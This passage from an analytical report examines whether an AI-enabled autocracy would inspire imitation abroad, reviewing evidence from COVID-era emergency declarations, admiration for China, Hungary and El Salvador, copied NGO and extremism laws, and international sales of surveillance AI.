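The two-step theory is more relevant. Its sample contains no democracies, so it cannot explain why democracies fall, but most of the autocracies that collapsed gave way to other autocracies. New rulers have to choose how to govern, and a successful AI-enabled autocracy would give them another option. At the historical rate, the world's 92 autocracies would have about seven breakdowns a year. If the foreign example led 5% of the new governments (an invented figure) to build an AI-enabled autocracy they would not otherwise have built, there would be three or four extra ones after ten years. Only the new governments' choice would count as contagion, not the coup or slump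 that cleared the way for it.

### Emergency powers in 2020

The first months of the COVID-19 pandemic allow a test of how governments respond to each other when they face the same threat. A state of emergency lets a government act faster and suspend some rights. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 180 states from 1 January to 12 June 2020. Of these, 101 declared an emergency because of the pandemic, nearly all between early March and early April.

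States in the same region tended to declare emergencies around the same dates, while the stage of the epidemic varied widely. This suggests that governments were not reacting only to the disease, since they would then have acted at similar stages. In East Asia, emergencies came after the curve of deaths had begun to flatten. In Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East they came much earlier, and 50 states worldwide declared an emergency before their first death. Lundgren and colleagues found no significant link between a country's deaths and its decision to declare an emergency. States were more likely to declare one when more states in their region already had, even after the study controlled for deaths, income, the age of the population and the strictness of existing measures.

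This is good evidence against the simplest common-shock explanation, but it does not prove copying. The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and governments everywhere could watch hospitals fill in Italy. Countries in one region also tend to share legal traditions, which may make emergency powers easier to use in Latin America than in South Asia, where few or no states declared an emergency. The measure of regional influence is a count of states, so it can rise higher in regions with more countries. Lundgren and colleagues got similar results when they used different regions and controlled for constitutional emergency powers, which reduces some of these doubts.

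The strongest result is that weak democracies were the most likely to declare an emergency. Strong autocracies already had most of the powers they wanted, and strong democracies had more to lose politically. Trinidad and Tobago was an exception in its region. The statistical model predicted that it would declare an emergency, but its prime minister thought that doing so would only give the police more power and citizens fewer rights. Its democratic institutions are stronger than those of most of its neighbours.

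Lundgren and colleagues suggest that when many governments in a region declare emergencies, each government's reputation suffers less. The same could happen with AI-enabled repression. A weak democracy might hesitate to be the first in its region to let the police search everyone's messages, but not to be the fifth. However, a state of emergency is much easier to copy than a form of government, because it needs only one decree, has an obvious justification, and can be lifted later.

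### Does autocracy spread in the same way?

Autocracy may spread more slowly than democracy but succeed more often. *Patterns of Diffusion* (Weyland 2016) compares the hasty and mostly unsuccessful uprisings of 1848 and the Arab Spring with two autocratic waves, in interwar Europe and in Latin America during the 1960s and 1970s. Armies and other established organizations led most of the attacks on democracy in these waves. They were slower to follow a foreign example but pursued their goals more effectively.

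This is plausible, but there have been too few waves to establish it. An attempt counts as a success here if the democracy fell, yet most of the interwar dictatorships did not closely resemble any foreign model. The comparison may also favour the autocrats, because a failed uprising is public, while a general who considers a coup and decides against it may leave no record. If many of these abandoned plans counted as failures, autocratic imitation would look less effective.

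Houle and colleagues give another reason to expect transitions to democracy and transitions away from it to spread differently. When democracy advances abroad, protesters learn how to bring a government down, while rulers learn which mistakes to avoid. Leaders in Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan, China and Russia, for example, used the experience of fallen autocracies to improve their own defences. The effects of these two kinds of learning partly cancel out. Houle and colleagues expect no such cancelling when a democracy ends, because ending one needs only a decision by the elite. They conclude that studies which combine transitions in both directions, such as Leeson and Dean's, have probably overestimated how far democratization spreads.

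If they are right, falls in democracy must spread more easily than the combined estimate suggests. If a third of all changes were falls, and rises spread at a rate of only 5%, falls would have to spread at about 23% for the overall average to be 11%. (The one-third and 5% figures are invented, and the real estimate is not a simple average.) The neighbour in the earlier example would then lose about 0.6 points instead of 0.28, but one collapse would still cause far fewer than one further collapse on average.

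Parliaments, judges and opposition parties can learn from democratic failures abroad, as Denmark's parties did in the 1930s, so Houle and colleagues probably go too far in assuming that only one side learns when a democracy falls. A general may not need popular consent, but an elected leader usually has to win at least one election before dismantling a democracy. A frightening example abroad could make that election harder to win.

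Some kinds of influence between countries may spread only democracy. Leeson and Dean suggest that countries compete for businesses and residents by limiting what governments can do to them, which could spread stronger checks on government but not weaker ones. *Activists Against Autocrats* cites work by Teorell in which regional organizations promoted moves towards democracy but did nothing to prevent moves away from it.

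Gleditsch and Ward come closest to measuring autocratic contagion directly, because they separately estimate the risk that a democracy breaks down and the chance that an autocracy becomes democratic. Their coefficients imply that a democracy is safer when more of its neighbours are democracies, and so at greater risk when more are autocracies. (One sentence in the article states the reverse, but the sign of the estimate is clear.) The estimate for 1951–1998 is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. In the data going back to 1875, it is three times its standard error.

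Other countries' regimes appear to have a weaker effect on democracies than on autocracies. In Gleditsch and Ward's results, the highest yearly risk that a democracy would become an autocracy was about half the highest yearly chance that an autocracy would become a democracy. The risk also fell the longer a country had been democratic. But Gleditsch and Ward did not test whether a neighbour's recent turn to autocracy raises the risk, so their result is open to the same objection about timing as the Mexican example. Gunitsky's results on great powers also suggest that autocracy can spread, although they do not separate emulation from force and payment.

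These estimates suggest that one mid-sized AI-enabled autocracy is unlikely to make neighbouring democracies collapse one after another. They are much weaker evidence about whether autocracies would copy each other. Polity and Freedom House scores measure elections, rights and limits on rulers, so they might not change if an existing dictatorship copied the whole system. A count of autocracies might not change either.

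## Regimes that others admire: China, Hungary and El Salvador

A country's officials can copy another regime in what they say, plan and build without changing the country's democracy score. China, Hungary and El Salvador have all attracted open admirers, but they differ in size and in how hard they have tried to attract them. China has 1.4 billion people and pays for a television network that broadcasts in seven languages. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, and until Viktor Orbán lost power in 2026, its government spent public money on conferences and think tanks that promoted his way of governing. El Salvador is smaller still and has relied mostly on the fame of its president, Nayib Bukele. Only China comes close to being an AI-enabled autocracy, but the other two show whether a small or mid-sized country can attract imitators.

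### China's appeal to foreign audiences

In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues tested whether China's advertising makes people abroad prefer its system. They first analysed more than 20,000 items from Chinese and American government media. The Chinese videos presented the Communist Party as a government that reduces poverty, builds infrastructure and responds to popular demands. The American ones praised civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship.

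In 2022 the team showed some of these videos to 6,276 people in 19 countries on six continents. *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (The Diplomat, 2024), written by a member of the team, describes the design. Each person watched two randomly assigned videos, which were either both Chinese, both American, one of each, or both about nature. The Chinese videos were clearly labelled and factually accurate, though slanted. Respondents then compared the Chinese and American models.

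| Videos watched | Preferred China's political model | Preferred China's economic model |
|---|---|---|
| Two about nature | 16% | 30% |
| Two Chinese | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese, one American | 32% | 40% |

*Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) found that two American videos raised the preference for the American political model by only eight percentage points. One reason may be that most people already preferred it.

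A shift of 38 points after two videos is very large, but it probably means that many people had weak opinions to begin with. They also knew little about China. In the group that watched nature videos, 43% believed that China had a democratic political system, 48% that its citizens had the right to free speech, and 25% that all adults voted for the national leader. Someone who likes China for these reasons has not chosen autocracy over democracy. The Chinese videos raised opinions of both China's democratic qualities and its performance. When people also watched an American video, they thought less of China's democratic qualities but still rated its performance highly. A reputation for growth and competence therefore seems harder to counter, and a prosperous AI-enabled autocracy would have that kind of reputation.

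The Chinese videos worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. They worked least well in the Middle East and North Africa, and in the combined group of Europe, North America and Oceania. Mazzocco suggests that messages about escaping poverty are more relevant in developing countries. The Diplomat also reports that people in Australia, Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom preferred China's models overall after watching one video of each kind. That is hard to reconcile with the 32% figure for all countries combined, unless many respondents had no clear preference.

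Respondents gave their opinions just after watching, so the results do not show how long the effect lasted. Outside an experiment, people also choose what to watch, and earlier research by Egami and colleagues found that those most persuaded by Chinese state television are the least likely to choose it. If 10% of a country's adults (an invented figure) watched videos from both sides and reacted like the mixed group, national support for China's political model would rise by only 1.6 points.

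A later experiment found that Chinese state media can lower opinions of China, which the researchers had not expected. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos from Chinese state media, others included videos by pro-China influencers, and the rest had neither. The influencers raised opinions of China, including its political system, mostly with videos about how advanced the Chinese economy is. The earlier study did not include the United States among its 19 countries, so the results for state media may differ because Americans are more suspicious of a rival's television. Incerti and colleagues estimate that the typical influencer account earns between $400 and $800 a month from this content. A regime that looks successful can therefore gain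 advocates without employing them, although their videos are still a small part of what TikTok users see.

### China's appeal to African governments

Governments decide whether to copy, so the opinions of leaders and planners matter more than those of television audiences. Leaders in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe have said they want to follow the China model. Hodzi and Åberg (2020), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, suggest that much of the model's appeal comes from its vagueness. Chinese officials insist that other countries cannot copy China's path, and scholars disagree about whether there is one China model, three or none. African leaders can therefore use the name to justify policies they want for other reasons, such as staying in power or obtaining money without political conditions. Salvatore Babones, a contributor to the special issue, complains that the model shows "what a country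 should be, but not how it should become".

Some of the copying was more serious. Elsje Fourie, a researcher at Maastricht University, interviewed 46 members of Ethiopia's elite and found that they consciously and voluntarily tried to emulate parts of China's development from 2005 until at least 2012. These interviews are better evidence of emulation than speeches, because they show how people involved in governing thought about the choice. But China was only one of their sources. According to African Studies Centre Leiden's *Do African elites really want to emulate a Chinese 'model' of development?*, elites in Ethiopia and Kenya often saw China's experience as part of a wider East Asian path.

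In Kenya, planners and business leaders looked more to Singapore and Malaysia. Fourie's *New Maps for Africa* explains that these countries shared Kenya's colonial history but had developed very differently since independence. ECDPM's *Making policies work* describes the lessons Kenya drew as more market-friendly than Ethiopia's. Kenyan planners consciously used foreign models in Vision 2030, the country's long-term development plan. Fourie's *Model students* (2014) takes this as evidence that African policymakers do not unthinkingly imitate whichever countries are rising.

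Kenya's current president, William Ruto, also holds up Singapore as an example. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, calls it an "ill-defined blueprint" and reports that Ruto at first mentioned South Korea, Japan and Malaysia too. All these countries have grown fast, but they have different forms of government, and South Korea and Japan are democracies. This weakens the second premise of the argument for contagion, that observers attribute a regime's success to its form of rule. Kenyan leaders seem to have attributed Asia's success to planning, investment and capable officials, and they kept holding competitive elections.

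Attempts to copy Asian success have had mixed results. Tanzania adapted parts of Mao's economic programme in the Arusha Declaration of 1967, and the policy failed. Decades later, Zimbabwe announced that it would "look east", but it lacked the administrative capacity to carry out the policies it admired. Ethiopia did much better by combining Chinese ideas with others. *China's Economic and Trade Cooperation* reports that African leaders are keen on special economic zones, which helped China industrialize, but African versions have had limited success. The regimes themselves seem to have changed little. Hodzi and Åberg cite a study by Simon Davidsson that found no evidence that economic engagement with China makes African countries more authoritarian.

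Public praise from a foreign leader adds little to this kind of evidence. Hodzi and Åberg argue that African leaders invoke the China model partly to signal allegiance to China in return for more trade on better terms. If so, a leader who has learned nothing from China has almost as much reason to praise it as one who has. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a president sincerely wants to copy China. If a sincere president would praise China with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6 (all invented figures), hearing the praise raises the observer's estimate only to 0.27. The praise may also be meant for voters at home, since Bader and Loughlin note that some leaders use their relations with an autocratic power to win votes.

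### Hungary's imitators

Orbán's model was more specific than China's, and politicians in a democracy could use it. *Learning to Backslide*, by Zuborova and Becker, describes how it worked. In 2010 Orbán's party won enough seats to change the constitution. It then lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced out 57 court leaders in 2012, and filled the vacancies with loyalists. Friendly businesspeople bought up media companies, and in 2018 they donated 476 outlets to a single foundation that the government exempted from competition law. Each step looked legal, but the V-Dem Institute reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy in 2019.

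Politicians abroad openly admired this. Jarosław Kaczyński, whose party governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, said that Orbán "gave us an example of how we can win". Alice Weidel, a leader of the German party AfD, called Orbán a beacon of freedom at a conference in Budapest in May 2025. Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, called Hungary "the model for conservative statecraft".

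Some of this praise is weaker evidence because of its circumstances. A centre funded by the Hungarian government organized the Budapest conference, and the government gave Roberts a medal. The Austrian politician Heinz-Christian Strache said in a video that he wanted a media landscape like Orbán's, and this is stronger evidence of what he wanted because he did not know he was being recorded. The video became public in May 2019, when he was vice-chancellor. The governing coalition collapsed within 48 hours, so he never had the chance to create such a landscape.

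Poland is the strongest case of actual copying. Kaczyński's party took over public broadcasting and packed the courts, as Orbán had done. In 2018 it also lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges, although the European Union's highest court had ruled against the same measure in Hungary in 2012. Copying a measure that a court had already ruled against is more convincing evidence than a general resemblance. But Kaczyński had already clashed with Poland's constitutional court when his party first governed, between 2005 and 2007. Orbán's example probably gave him methods and some confidence that they would work, but not the wish to control the courts.

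This fits Buzogány's finding that domestic politics shaped Hungary's own path more than Russia did. According to Bader and Loughlin, Hungarians' historically rooted scepticism about Russia also limited how far Russian ideas could spread.

Zuborova and Becker also count Israel's 2023 judicial reform as a close copy, because it would have weakened the Supreme Court's powers of review and let the governing coalition control judicial appointments. But mass protests followed, parliament passed only part of the plan that year, and the court struck down the most important piece in January 2024. The case that the United States copied Hungary is weaker. Zuborova and Becker argue that Project 2025, a plan for government that the Heritage Foundation led, brought Hungarian lessons to Washington, and they report that the Trump administration had carried out 42% of its goals by March 2025. This figure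 does not show that any of the goals came from Hungary, and American conservatives had wanted many of them for decades.

Orbán's defeat in 2026 makes his model less attractive to leaders who mainly want to stay in office. It kept him in power for sixteen years, and Kaczyński's version lasted only eight. Both men lost power through elections, which is evidence against the fifth premise, that attempts at copying produce lasting autocracies. But sixteen years is a long time for an elected government, and a politician who admires Hungary for its migration policy has no reason to change that opinion. Future Hungarian governments are unlikely to keep paying for events that advertise Orbán.

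After Orbán's defeat, some of his admirers may become more moderate, as Perón did when fascism was losing the war. Others may conclude that Orbán left the opposition too much freedom, and look for better ways to watch and divide their own opponents. AI-enabled control would appeal to this second group. It is too early to know which response will be more common.

### El Salvador's prisons and emergency powers

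Bukele's reputation depends on the fall in crime. El Salvador had more than 100 homicides per 100,000 people in 2015, one of the highest rates in the world, and by 2024 the official rate was below two. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, the legislature declared a state of emergency that suspended several legal rights, and it has renewed the emergency ever since. The police and army have arrested more than 80,000 people, and a prison with room for 40,000 opened in 2023.

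In 2021 Bukele's allies in the legislature dismissed the judges of the Constitutional Chamber, El Salvador's highest constitutional court, removing a check on his power. Zuborova and Becker report that some analysts call his methods "orbanismo tropical" because he used gang violence much as Orbán used migration. The resemblance is too loose to show that he copied Hungary. Orbán removed judges through a retirement rule, while Bukele's allies did it in a single vote, and many elected presidents have moved against hostile courts without a foreign example.

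Honduras and Ecuador adopted measures like Bukele's. President Xiomara Castro of Honduras suspended some constitutional rights in high-crime areas in December 2022, and later announced a prison for 20,000 people. In January 2024, President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador declared that the country was in an internal armed conflict with its gangs. He sent soldiers into the streets and prisons, and built a new high-security prison. Both governments faced severe gang violence of their own, which explains part of the similarity. But the huge new prisons and the publicity around them suggest that both governments were also copying El Salvador.

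Neither president copied the political part of the model. They did not dismiss the constitutional court, nor did they abolish limits on re-election as El Salvador did in 2025. Castro's party lost the Honduran election of November 2025, and in the same month Ecuadorian voters rejected Noboa's proposal to have a new constitution written. Copying parts of the model harmed some people's rights, but it has not so far produced another regime like Bukele's.

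Copying El Salvador's crackdown also did not reduce crime elsewhere as much as it fell in El Salvador. Homicides in Honduras continued to decline, but they had been declining for most of the previous decade. In Ecuador they fell in 2024 and then rose to a record in 2025. One reason may be that imitators misread how El Salvador reduced crime. Its homicide rate had already fallen to about 18 per 100,000 in 2021, before the mass arrests began. That year, the United States Treasury accused Bukele's officials of secretly bargaining with the gangs. A government that copies only the state of emergency and the prison is therefore copying measures that came after most of the improvement.

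El Salvador is nevertheless evidence that contagion can start from a smaller state. It has about six million people and could neither pay nor threaten its neighbours into following it, yet it became an example for Ecuador, which has three times as many people. A vivid success on a problem that other governments share can apparently make up for a lack of power. This fits Weyland's account of mental shortcuts, since a photograph of a full prison is easier to remember than a homicide trend.

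### Soldiers and their roommates

Foreign examples might also spread indirectly, if people who come to admire them persuade others at home. *Is Support for Authoritarian Rule Contagious?* (Dahlum, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on this in the Norwegian army. On their first day of service in September 2022, recruits rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a country needs a strong, effective leader, even one who sometimes ignores elections or parliament. About 22% agreed and 48% disagreed. The researchers then randomly assigned them to 135 rooms, where they lived together for eight weeks of basic training before answering again.

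The random assignment matters because people normally choose friends who already think as they do. Recruits whose roommates had scored one point higher at the start ended up about 0.16 points higher. Only eight of a thousand simulated reassignments of recruits to rooms produced an effect as large. The influence worked in both directions, so average support across the camp did not change.

Dahlum and colleagues compare the one-point difference to replacing Norwegian roommates with Chinese ones, based on average answers in an international survey. Eight weeks with such roommates would move a Norwegian's support roughly to the French level. The experiment found no detectable effect on three related measures, including views on whether the military may take over from an incompetent government. The researchers had expected these to be harder to change. They also had no starting scores for them,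 which made the test less sensitive.

A second experiment may be closer to how people react to news. At the end of training, the researchers told some recruits that the strong-leader statement was somewhat popular among their fellow recruits, since only a minority disagreed with it. They told others that it was somewhat unpopular, since more disagreed than agreed. Both descriptions were true because many recruits had chosen the middle answer. Those who heard the first description scored 0.42 points higher than those who heard the second. Similar messages also changed answers in samples of 1,500 Norwegians and more than 25,000 people from over 29 countries. Some participants may only have become more willing to admit an opinion they already held, but that could also matter politically.

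If people in general influenced each other as much as the roommates did, they would slightly magnify any effect from abroad. A foreign success that directly raised average support for strongman rule by one point would raise it by $1/(1-0.16)$, or about 1.2 points, in total. The real magnification is probably smaller, because the roommates were strangers who shared a bedroom for eight weeks, and most people do not have such close contact. Dahlum and colleagues also warn that young recruits in a camp may be unusually impressionable.

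The experiment is only indirect evidence of contagion between countries. No recruit learned about a foreign regime, and none had the power to change Norway's. Recruits also risked nothing by ticking a different box, whereas a president considering an AI-enabled autocracy has advisers, rivals and something to lose. The closest parallel would be a leader learning at a regional summit that most of the other leaders no longer care much about free elections, but there is no randomized evidence on how leaders respond to that.

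### From liking a regime to adopting it

The best data cover ordinary people, who have the least power to adopt a foreign regime. Researchers have tested the opinions of tens of thousands of them, while the most direct evidence on those who govern comes from 46 interviews in Ethiopia. Bader and Loughlin point out that public opinion constrains leaders mainly where elections or the threat of protest give it force. In a closed dictatorship, public opinion might have little effect on whether a ruler copies a foreign system.

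Admirers with some influence often want only part of a regime. Kenya's planners wanted growth like Singapore's, and Fourie notes that they had relatively little influence in Kenyan politics even to pursue that. Strache wanted media like Orbán's, and Noboa wanted prisons like Bukele's. A whole regime is much harder to adopt because its parts depend on each other. Bukele could maintain a state of emergency for years because no independent court could end it. A president who copies only the state of emergency may soon have to end it or defy the judges.

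That dependence could also lead a government further than it intended. A president who introduces mass arrests to reduce crime and is then blocked by the constitutional court has a new reason to remove judges, as El Salvador did. An AI system that flags suspects could create the same pressure if courts kept releasing the people it flagged. None of the borrowers described here has copied the whole model, but the earliest had governed under a state of emergency for only about three years when voters removed its party.

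Governments can also adopt methods from regimes they dislike. Castro leads a left-wing party and had no political reason to admit copying Bukele, who had become a favourite of the American right, but her government still used a state of emergency and planned a giant prison.

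## Laws, censorship and surveillance tools that have spread

Selective borrowing is easiest to trace in laws and technology, because parliaments publish their laws and companies announce their sales. This borrowing matters most for existing autocracies, which could become AI-enabled just by acquiring enough AI tools to depend on them.

### Laws against independent organizations

Since the late 1990s, many governments have made it harder for nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), such as charities and human rights groups, to register, receive money from abroad or take part in politics. More than 60 countries have limited foreign funding, according to *Contentions over World Culture*. *Illiberal Norm Diffusion* (Glasius, Schalk and de Lange, 2020) tracked eleven types of restriction in 96 countries from 1992 to 2016. It found slightly fewer restrictions where the number of NGOs was growing faster,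 which suggests that governments were not reacting to that growth.

One study of restrictions on NGOs mainly examined what governments learn from their region. Officials might restrict NGOs as a precaution after seeing mass protests nearby, or they might copy restrictions that neighbouring governments have adopted. Regional protests in the previous year made no clear difference, but neighbours' laws did. If the other countries in a region had one more restriction on average, a country had about twice as many restrictions itself. The increase was about 50% when the study defined neighbours as countries within 950 kilometres.

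These estimates probably overstate the copying. Governments rarely repeal such laws, and the model compares countries instead of following each country's changes over time. Neighbours with similar courts and rulers would therefore seem to influence each other even if their officials never read a foreign law.

Glasius and colleagues also looked at when countries first adopted three restrictions, including special rules for registering foreign-funded NGOs. Their estimates imply that if the share of a region's countries with such rules rises by ten percentage points, the remaining countries adopt them at a rate 17% to 30% higher, depending on how one defines the region. The results for the other two restrictions were less stable and rested on only about 20 adoptions each.

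The wording of the laws is better evidence. Glasius and colleagues read 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa and found provisions that closely resembled foreign ones in 20 of them. Bahrain's law of 1989 banned associations from receiving foreign money and required official permission to send money abroad, but made an exception for sending books and leaflets. Oman's law of 2000 had the same rules and the same exception. Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates followed between 2004 and 2008. The exception is so specific that coincidence is unlikely. Oman may have copied Bahrain, or both may have copied an older Egyptian or Saudi law.

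The dates of similar laws can be misleading about which country copied the other. Yemen in 2001 and Egypt in 2002 both set out, in five consecutive articles, the same steps for a foreign organization to get permission to work in the country, with the same deadlines of 15 and 60 days. Yemen probably copied Egypt, despite passing its law a year earlier, because Egypt's parliament had already approved an almost identical law in 1999. A court struck down that law because of procedural irregularities.

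Each country combined articles from foreign NGO laws with its own legal traditions, and none copied a whole law. Great powers had little to do with the spread, since Brazil, Russia, India and China adopted restrictions later than many smaller countries. The borrowing was also voluntary, since nobody was selling anything. Matching text shows where a law's wording came from, but it doesn't show that a foreign example prompted the decision to pass the law. Many of these governments would probably have restricted NGOs without one.

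Glasius and colleagues suggest that examples matter because each new law makes the next one less embarrassing to pass, as may have happened with emergency declarations in 2020. The restrictions that governments chose fit this idea. About 61% of the countries made registration burdensome, which a government can defend as ordinary paperwork, while only 6% banned all foreign funding. Restrictions also increased about as fast in regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features as in full autocracies.

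### Russian law in Central Asia

Copying is more extensive in the former Soviet Union. *Authoritarian legal harmonization in the post-Soviet space* (Lemon and Antonov, 2020) used software to compare the texts of 34 laws and decrees from Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and traced how the laws came about. The most similar were laws on extremism, terrorism and police searches, all of which these governments use to pursue political opponents. Russia usually acted first. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, the poorest of the five countries and both dependent on Russia, followed it most closely.

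24.kg's *79% of Kyrgyz laws on terrorism and extremism copied from Russian ones* reports figures that Lemon posted online. By his count, Kyrgyzstan had copied 79% of its legislation on terrorism and extremism from Russian law, Tajikistan 56%, Uzbekistan 5% and Kazakhstan 4%. All four were Soviet republics, so a shared legal inheritance cannot explain the gap. Dependence on Russia is a better explanation, but dependent countries could have copied Russian laws because Russia pressed them to or because Russian texts were the easiest to use.

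An investigation by the Kyrgyz service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty suggests that ease of copying was a major reason Russian laws spread to Kyrgyzstan. Fergana's *40% of Kyrgyz draft laws copy and paste from Russian legislation* reports that the journalists ran 805 Kyrgyz bills through a plagiarism checker. They found articles similar to Russian ones in 40% of the bills, and 17 bills were almost complete copies. One member of parliament's bill on protecting children from harmful information took 20 of its 22 articles from Russian law. Another bill by the same member still contained a reference to a "federal agency", although Kyrgyzstan is not a federation.

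The journalists checked bills on every subject, so much of this copying had nothing to do with repression. A former member of parliament defended it by saying that Kyrgyzstan needs matching laws because it belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. The 79% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that Kyrgyz leaders admired Russian repression. But routine copying could still help repression spread, because a parliament that already copies Russia's consumer laws will find it easy to copy its extremism laws too.

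Some of the shared text may come from model laws. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, has an Interparliamentary Assembly that drafts laws for its members to adopt. According to *CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (Lazareva, 2025), the assembly has produced about 650 model laws and other documents, and Russian representatives have always chaired it. This gives Russia a way to export its laws without threatening anyone. But Kazakhstan, a member, copied very little of Russia's terrorism legislation, so membership alone does not force a country to copy.

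Kyrgyzstan would almost certainly have passed some kind of terrorism law without Russia's example, because governments worldwide did so after the attacks of September 2001. Russia's example probably mattered more for laws that respond to no obvious shared problem. CAPS Unlock's *Civil society in Central Asia* gives the example of Kyrgyzstan's 2024 law on foreign agents, which came twelve years after Russia's. Russia's law was itself a more restrictive version of an American one, the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Autocrats can therefore borrow from democracies, and a search limited to autocratic models would miss this.

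Similar laws are not necessarily evidence of copying. CAPS Unlock notes that Uzbekistan's recent legislation on "undesirable" individuals may differ from Russia's similar-sounding laws. Baltic Worlds' *The common space of neo-authoritarianism in post-Soviet Eurasia* (2018) describes restrictive laws spreading across the region at about the same time, but the governments may have passed them partly because they all feared uprisings.

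### Learning from failed crackdowns

Police tactics leave less of a record than laws, but Belarus shows how governments learn them. Uprisings brought down the rulers of Serbia in 2000 and Georgia in 2003, and overturned a rigged election in Ukraine in 2004. In 2005 the Belarusian security service compiled a dossier on these revolts, using reports from the embassy in Kyiv. The next year, the authorities still made the mistake of letting protesters set up a tent camp in the centre of Minsk. Clearing it took a lot of force and led to more Western sanctions. When protests broke out again in 2010, the police made arrests quickly and kept people from gathering in the city centre.

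Russia then used Belarusian methods against its own protesters in 2011 and 2012, although it was far more powerful than Belarus. Rulers apparently look for experience that fits their problem, wherever it comes from. Belarus would have changed its tactics even without foreign examples, because it had learned the same lesson from its own failure in 2006.

Rulers can also draw the wrong lesson. Viktor Yanukovych lost his chance at Ukraine's presidency in the 2004 uprising and won the office in 2010. He seems to have concluded that former president Leonid Kuchma had tolerated too many rival factions, so he cut them off from power and money. When mass protests began in 2013, the excluded factions helped remove him. Foreign admirers of an AI-enabled autocracy could make a similar mistake, for instance by copying its surveillance of officials when its success depended on keeping them loyal.

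### Censorship and internet sovereignty

The evidence that governments copy digital censorship is weaker than the evidence that they copy laws. Solis and Patterson (2023), in *In backsliding democracies, governments emulate Russian and Chinese digital censorship tactics*, describe a study by AidData, a university research group at William & Mary. AidData listed the tools that Russia and China use, from restrictive laws and regulators to blocked content and methods that make people censor themselves, and then looked for the same tools in Azerbaijan, Nicaragua, Serbia, Turkey and Uganda.

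The team found overlaps, but any government that censors the internet needs a law, an agency to apply it and a way to block websites. The study covered only countries where democracy was declining, so it cannot show whether those countries used more of these tools than others. The researchers say their analysis was not causal. All five governments might well have censored the internet without Russia or China.

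The study is more informative about which methods a country can adopt. China began censoring the internet before most of its people were online, while the Russian internet was largely uncensored until the early 2010s. Ugandans and Nicaraguans rely less on the internet than Serbians and Turks, so Chinese-style control may be easier to introduce in Uganda and Nicaragua. People in Serbia and Turkey already depend on Western apps, and a government that blocked those apps would annoy many of its own supporters.

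China and Russia have also promoted "internet sovereignty", the principle that each state should control the internet within its borders. Harnisch (2020), in *Spreading Cyber-Autocracy?*, found that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes both countries and several Central Asian states, had limited success in spreading such norms, even though most of its members are autocracies that fear uprisings. Governments learn from each other more readily when they don't fear for their independence from a great power and are not competing with an autocratic neighbour for legitimacy. Harnisch thinks other scholars have paid too little attention to conflicts among autocracies.

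*Emerging illiberal norms* (2021) gives Russia and China a more active role, describing how they build regional coalitions behind norms of content control and then take those norms to international organizations. The two accounts are compatible, because a Central Asian government can vote with China at the United Nations and still refuse to let a Chinese company run its network. Such refusals could limit the influence of an AI-enabled great power. A mid-sized AI-enabled autocracy would impress fewer governments, but its neighbours would have less reason to fear depending on it.

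### Who buys surveillance AI

Surveillance technology is closer than NGO law to the hypothetical AI-enabled autocracy, and the best data on it come from company announcements. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used software to search company websites and news reports for international sales of facial recognition and similar AI between 2008 and 2021, and had people check the results. They counted 1,636 deals. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Most of their analysis covers the 100 largest economies.

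| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, largely because they are richer. Beraja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, by which they mean that these countries import more of it relative to other advanced technologies, such as robots. Once the model controls for income and distance, weak democracies and autocracies are about as likely as mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given exporter, but less likely to buy the other technologies.

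The preference for China is clearer. Weak democracies and autocracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy China's surveillance AI, relative to its other high-technology exports. American exports showed no such pattern. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had publicly restricted such sales, but the result for China was similar, though smaller, for deals made before the first restriction in 2018.

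Weak democracies and autocracies were also about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when they had one standard deviation more unrest. There was no similar increase in the two following years, in mature democracies, or in purchases of American AI. Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern, which makes it more likely that governments wanted the AI, like the arms, to control their opponents.

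This is the most direct evidence of pull (buyers wanting the technology for their own reasons), but it isn't conclusive. The estimates are only about twice their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The measure of unrest comes from news reports and includes threats, sanctions and investigations as well as protests. With yearly data, Beraja and colleagues cannot tell whether a contract came before or after that year's trouble started, and a large surveillance system can take many months to negotiate. A salesperson might also visit a government because it has just had riots.

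They did test two versions of the opposite explanation, that China pushed the technology on buyers. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI, and Chinese investment in infrastructure did not rise in years of unrest. These results count against the idea that governments mostly took cameras as part of a larger package of Chinese aid and investment. But the data could not show whether China quietly subsidized the sales. Most governments that bought during unrest would probably have tried to strengthen their control anyway, though not always with AI.

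### What the sellers add

Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist, gives China a larger role. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) found that countries were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms if they were strategically important to China, and also if they had high crime rates. Some buyers therefore probably wanted to fight crime and, at least at first, had no plans to use the platforms against the opposition.

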